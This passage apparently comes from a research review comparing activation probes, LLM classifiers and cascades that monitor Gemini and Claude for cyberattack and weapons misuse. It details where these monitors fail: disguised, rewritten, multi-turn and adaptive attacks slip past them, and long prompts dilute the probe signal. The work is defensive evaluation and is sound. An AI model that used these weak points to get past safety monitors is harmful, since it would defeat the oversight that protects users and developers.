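A probe trained with rolling means and tested with MultiMax scored lower than the selected probe, at 2.50%, but with much more uncertainty. When the researchers resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat both linear probes every time and the ordinary attention probe more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat the best AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. The researchers chose the probe after seeing the test results, so its score probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

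The selected probe solved the length problem but still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks, of which the training data had only 41 examples. The linear probe with a moving average missed only 5.41% of these attacks, but it also flagged most of the similar benign conversations.

A later comparison was less favourable to the rolling design. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested it on conversations about chemical weapons, using a version of AUROC that gives more weight to performance at low false positive rates. With activations from Llama 3.1, the rolling attention probe scored 70.1%, compared with 78.9% for an Anthropic design that averages linear scores over 16 tokens. They argued that the rolling probe scored lower because, when it takes a maximum, a few technical terms can determine the result, even though legitimate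 experts use the same terms. Averaging the eight highest-scoring windows improved the results, and also penalising uneven scores on benign training examples improved them further.

Several of these researchers work at Anthropic, so they were comparing DeepMind's design with their own company's. The study is good evidence that the rolling probe can be too sensitive to technical vocabulary, but its conversations about weapons averaged only about 3,000 tokens, so it does not test how well either design works on inputs of 900,000 tokens.

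### Training on long prompts, automated search and random starts

The lowest weighted error of any probe, 2.38%, came from an ordinary attention probe trained on both short and long prompts. The attention design can therefore handle long prompts if it is trained on enough of them. However, training on long prompts took 22 times as much compute. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens do not fit into the memory of Google's AI chips all at once, so the researchers had to build a system to move them in and out during training.

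The new designs nearly match the results of training on long prompts, at a much lower cost. A developer who needs only one probe might still pay to train on long prompts, since a probe is small. The saving matters more to a developer who wants to train thousands of candidate probes.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for better probe designs. In this system, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, using the best versions as examples for further attempts. Starting from a simple attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. An early one was essentially MultiMax with an extra weight for each head, although the system had not been given the MultiMax design. Like MultiMax, the best final design uses extreme values, in this case both the highest and the lowest value of each learned feature across the prompt. Late in the run, some programs contained comments about ideas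 such as "Holographic Attention", which the researchers attributed to an instruction asking for crazy suggestions.

The final design scored 2.53%, compared with 3.53% for the ordinary attention probe. This improvement was smaller than the search results had suggested, partly because the search sometimes favored designs that had lucky training runs. The comparison is also flawed because the search used error rates on some long prompts to decide which designs to keep, although the designs' weights were trained only on short prompts. Kramár and colleagues argued that this had not significantly contaminated the results, because the final design also did well on public datasets with a different model. This is weak evidence, because the ordinary attention probe did equally well on those datasets and still failed on long prompts.

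A probe's training starts from random weights, and different starts can lead to quite different probes. The researchers therefore trained each design from 100 random starts, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced the weighted test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, though the median reduction was only 0.3 points. The choice of design made more than ten times as much difference as that median gain. The seed that did best on the test data was often much better than the one they picked, which suggests that the validation data did not represent the test conditions very well.

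### How the results fit with the 2025 linear probe

Ten months earlier, Smith and colleagues had reported an AUROC of about 0.999 for a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, including new jailbreaks. The failures on Gemini do not necessarily contradict that result, because the two studies differed in model, topic, prompt length, method of combining tokens and measure of success.

The choice of measure alone could explain a large difference between the results. In the invented example, the long attack has a mean score very slightly above −1, while a prompt containing only code has a mean of exactly −1. A probe that ranked every long attack above every long benign prompt by this margin would have an AUROC of 1.0, but at the threshold of 0 that worked on short prompts, it would miss every attack. The 2025 result reflects only the ranking, whereas the probes for Gemini had to use a threshold set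 in advance.

The topic probably mattered too, since the linear probe that used the mean made errors even on short prompts, missing 13.69% of attacks and flagging 11.41% of hard negatives. The 2025 test used general requests, where harmful and harmless are often easier to tell apart than attacking and defending a computer system.

How the probe combines tokens has the clearest effect. Smith and colleagues had used the highest-scoring token or the closing token, not the mean. On Gemini, taking the maximum of a moving average instead of the mean reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 70.48% to 2.95%, but caused more false alarms. Both versions start from a linear probe trained in the same way, so a linear probe can still pick up disguised attacks in Gemini's activations, and much of the failure comes from averaging that signal away. Kramár and colleagues did not report results for a probe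 that reads only the closing token, so it is unclear whether that method would work after 900,000 tokens of code.

The DeepMind researchers acknowledged that their linear probes were also poorly tuned. They repeated the comparison with activations from Gemma 2 9B on public datasets from an earlier study by Kantamneni and colleagues, covering subjects such as ethics and news. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while the earlier study's logistic regression, which is also linear, reached about 0.95. The DeepMind researchers attributed the gap to training settings designed for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Attention probes and AlphaEvolve's designs both reached about 0.98. The rolling design had no advantage over ordinary attention on these datasets, where training and test data were similar.

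A well-tuned linear probe might therefore have come closer to the new designs on Gemini's short prompts. Poor tuning is much less likely to explain its failure on long prompts, because a probe trained the same way missed only 1.73% of long attacks once it no longer averaged over the whole prompt.

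## Probes compared and combined with LLM classifiers in 2026

A probe that takes little compute is useful if it does nearly as well as a language model that reads the prompt, or if it lets a developer call that model less often. Kramár and colleagues tested both possibilities on their cyberattack data. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro as LLM classifiers, all with the same instructions for recognising cyber misuse. They tried eight other sets of instructions, but none reduced both false alarms and missed attacks. They did not train the models further for this task, so a specialised LLM classifier might do better.

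| | Selected probe | Flash | Pro | Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% | 6.71% | 25.50% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% | 16.01% | 11.37% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% | 13.42% | 55.41% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 13.51% | 20.85% | 27.41% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% | 10.64% | 10.64% |
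| Automatically rewritten attacks missed | 42.46% | 20.65% | 33.87% | 41.76% |
| Weighted test error | 2.64% | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% |
| Weighted test error if misses count 1, not 5 | 0.88% | 1.32% | 0.94% | 1.78% |

On the main measure, Flash scores best and the probe ranks third, ahead of Flash Lite. The probe matches Flash on short attacks and beats it on long attacks and existing jailbreaks. Flash raises fewer false alarms than the probe on ordinary prompts and misses about half as many rewritten and multi-turn attacks.

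### How the price of a missed attack changes the ranking

The last row of the table reverses the order of the top three. An LLM classifier answers yes or no, so its errors stay the same however they are weighted. A probe outputs a number, so the researchers can choose a new threshold to suit the new weights. When a miss counts for less, the best threshold is higher. At that threshold, the probe flags only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts and 2.01% of short hard negatives, but it misses 16.71% of short attacks and 69.61% of rewritten ones. Few developers would want this monitor as their main defence, despite its low score of 0.88%.

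Even this lead is uncertain, because the paper's scores don't match its error rates. Applying the stated weights to the error rates and counting misses once gives 1.44% for Pro, 1.60% for Flash and 1.65% for the probe. If misses are counted five times, the ranking matches the paper's.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether probes or language models performed better. In one caption, Kramár and colleagues write that their probes achieve "better performance than language models" at over 10,000 times lower cost. They also write that one variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, although its error is 2.50%. Elsewhere they call their best probes comparable to Flash and Pro, which fits the main results better. The claims that probes performed better would fit the older weighting, so they may come from an earlier draft.

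The error bars do not settle the matter either, because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Those for probes show how much the result would change if the probes were retrained, while those for language models, which the researchers ran once, show the uncertainty from a limited number of test prompts.

### Combining a probe with a language model

A cascade uses the probe for clear cases and the language model for uncertain ones. With a probe score s and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the rule is:

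- s ≤ τ₁: benign
- τ₁ < s < τ₂: the language model decides
- s ≥ τ₂: harmful

Suppose τ₁ is −2 and τ₂ is 3. A request to sort a list in Python scores −6, so the cascade passes it as benign. A request for help breaking into a company's network scores 5, so the cascade flags it. Neither request requires a call to the language model. A request to check code for security holes could serve attack or defence. It scores 0.5, between the two thresholds, so the cascade sends it to the language model, which classifies it as benign.

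The language model cannot correct the probe's confident mistakes. If a well-disguised attack scored −3 on the probe, the cascade would let it through, even if the language model would have caught it.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every prompt to the language model, then hand prompts back to the probe from both ends of the score range. If the probe takes over the k lowest-scoring prompts and calls them benign, the total error changes by

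L(k) = Σᵢ (loss if prompt i counts as benign − loss if the language model decides)

where the sum runs over those k prompts. A similar function, R(k), covers the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe calls harmful. The two ends do not affect each other, so the algorithm can compare them and expand the probe's share wherever this adds the least error per call saved. Some terms are negative because the probe is right where the language model is wrong. This is how a cascade can have a lower error than either of its parts.

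According to the paper, combining the selected probe with Flash produced a lower error than using either alone, at roughly 1/50 of Flash's cost. Combining the probe with Flash also worked better than combining it with Pro at every cost level, even though the researchers ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars are wide, and they overlap for most of the cascades and single classifiers. The researchers also drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the lowest point on a curve probably looks a little better than it would on new prompts. They did not consider this a serious problem because they varied so little.

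The best cascade passes 8% of prompts to Flash according to the paper's main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. If every prompt cost the same to process, the cascade would cost about 1/12 or 1/33 as much as Flash, not 1/50. The mismatch may arise because prompt lengths vary enormously, or because the 1/50 figure comes from a different pair of thresholds.

### Attacks that still get through

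The probe misses few existing jailbreaks, but it misses newly disguised attacks more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro created these disguises by automatically rewriting each short attack. Rewriting could have made some requests harmless, so the researchers also checked the responses. An attack counted as successful only if it got past the monitor and drew a response at least as harmful as the one a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original request.

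The selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten attacks, but another probe, the rolling variant tested with MultiMax, missed 22.97%, close to Flash's 20.65%. It also missed fewer multi-turn attacks than the selected probe, 22.01%.

Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. They cite research arguing that preventing such attacks may be impossible. Flash also missed a fifth of the rewritten attacks, so adding a language model does not remove the problem.

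### Probes in Gemini

According to the paper, its findings "directly informed" Google DeepMind's deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in the public versions of Gemini. A separate team at Google worked with the researchers to add the probes. The paper does not specify which probe design Google deployed, whether a language model checks the probes' alarms, what happens to a prompt after an alarm, or the deployed system's false alarm and miss rates.

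Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers runtime safeguards, monitoring after launch, and action against accounts. A probe in such a system does not have to stop every attack by itself, since repeated suspicious prompts can also count against a user.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic published measurements from real traffic in the same month as DeepMind's paper. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Like DeepMind's cascade, it starts with a probe that takes little compute, but it differs in three ways.

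The probe is linear and reads activations from every layer, not just the middle one. In tests on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the all-layer version let through roughly 1.4% of attacks, and versions with fewer layers did worse. Kramár and colleagues did not compare their probes with all-layer probes, which they list as a limitation. Using one layer let them store the activations on disk and test thousands of designs quickly.

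The system also monitors the model's reply, together with the prompt, as the reply is generated. Some attacks look harmless in the prompt and become recognisable only when the model begins to answer. Monitoring during generation makes the probe harder to train, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe must judge each part as it arrives. Anthropic's researchers therefore weight each token's training loss in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's smoothed score at that token. This reduces the penalty for low scores on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange and increases the penalty for confident false alarms in harmless exchanges.

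Finally, Anthropic's probe never blocks anything alone. When its score is high enough, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the scores of a probe and an LLM classifier works better than using either alone because the two make different mistakes. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two language models trained for the same job. The probe alone nearly matched the Haiku classifier at stopping attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. He and colleagues found that DeepMind's rolling probe was similarly sensitive to technical vocabulary.

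Anthropic tested the system on live traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computing power of a language model that checks every exchange.

There is less evidence on robustness. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. At the rate found for Anthropic's previous system, the same number of attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, so the comparison is based on very few events. The tests of the probe itself cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so its performance on the longer prompts that Gemini accepts is unknown.

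### Do malicious-input probes generalise?

Other researchers tested similar methods on open models in late 2026. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, collected 13 public datasets of jailbreaks, hidden instructions and ordinary chat. They trained linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out. Fomin had earlier found that AUROC is 0.08 to 0.16 lower in this kind of test than on new prompts from the training datasets.

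The Llama probe had an AUROC of only about 0.81 on HarmBench, the source of the harmful training prompts in DeepMind's 2025 study, when that dataset was held out. Following the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the AUROC to 0.91. Across the nine datasets with malicious prompts, the average gain was 0.038 for Llama, 0.032 for Gemma and 0.006 for Qwen, whose probes were already near the maximum. The instruction generally improved attention and MultiMax probes too.

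David and Fomin's version of this method avoids the separate run of the model that Tillman and Mossing's needs. They reuse the model's stored computations for the prompt, process 29 extra tokens, read the probe, and discard those tokens before the model replies. This takes little enough compute for a monitor to check every prompt.

Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without explaining either label, improved AUROC almost as much as naming the malicious category. The real labels did better only when the false positive rate was limited to 1%. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

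A good AUROC on new data does not guarantee a useful alarm, as McKenzie and colleagues' probe had shown. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) set thresholds in advance and measured how they performed on test data. A monitor for high-stakes inputs that combined activations with visible text had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught only 64% of cases when its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. Another monitor, which predicted whether an AI agent would obey instructions planted in its data, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 cases with the same false alarm limit. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms on that task gave 19% to 20%.

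One reason is that a monitor may check the same task many times, and false alarms add up over checks as they do over the tokens of a long prompt. With an independent false alarm rate of 5% per check, ten checks have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Gao also calculates how many independent benign examples a developer needs to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below α:

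m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

A limit of 5% requires at least 59 examples, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. DeepMind had 8,283 ordinary prompts for setting its thresholds, which is enough for either limit, but the guarantee holds only if live prompts come from the same distribution.

### What the detectors read

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested activation probes and guard models on a related task, deciding whether a case breaks a written rule. Deleting the rule, scrambling it or swapping it for another did not change any detector's accuracy, so the detectors were responding to how bad the case looked rather than to whether it broke the rule.

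Their own simple probe takes the difference between the mean activations of compliant and violating texts, using about ten labelled pairs from each data source, and scores new texts along that direction. The researchers left each of 11 data sources out of training in turn and tested the probe on it. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.728, the same as that of a classifier that only counts words, but it did much better than that classifier on the regulatory cases and much worse on legal questions. When the researchers withheld all the safety data or all the compliance data, performance on the missing type fell to about chance.

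These probes read a model with only one billion parameters. Harmful intent also does not depend on a written rule in the same way, so the result is most relevant to cases where the policy matters, such as security research that a developer permits for only some users. A language model could apply the rule when it reasoned step by step, which supports using a reasoning model as the second stage of a cascade. Kramár and colleagues had set Pro's reasoning to the minimum, so their comparison does not show how much a higher setting would help.

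### Do monitors need the original activations?

Probes would have a special advantage if the model's computations contained information that nobody could recover from the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this with four open models in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026). Their monitors were small trainable additions to the model that can draw on more of its computations than a typical probe can. The monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or, in a second task, because of an instruction planted in its data.

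Some monitors used the computations that produced the answer. Others used the same model's computations when it reprocessed the conversation in a different form, for example with the whole exchange pasted into one message. In the task with hints, monitors using the original computations achieved AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the best alternatives. The original computations consistently gave better results, but their average advantage never exceeded 0.014. The advantage was often larger when rephrasing the input changed the model's behaviour.

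Harmful intent is a property of the prompt, so access to the guarded model's computations should matter even less for detecting it than for predicting the model's own behaviour. This suggests that the main advantage of using the guarded model's activations is that it takes little extra compute.

### How few harmful examples are enough

Developers usually have many ordinary prompts but few examples of a new kind of attack. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers with one to ten positive examples. For the five best types of probe, using all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of equal numbers of each class raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit almost disappeared.

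Doubling the number of positive examples by adding spam written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the positive examples by 10 or 20 this way made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text.

Neither task involved harmful requests, and spam is an easy concept for a modern language model. On text messages, the email spam probes trained on all the negatives caught slightly less spam at a 1% false positive rate than those trained on a balanced set. Extra benign data can therefore help a developer start monitoring for a new attack, but the developer still needs varied examples of that attack.
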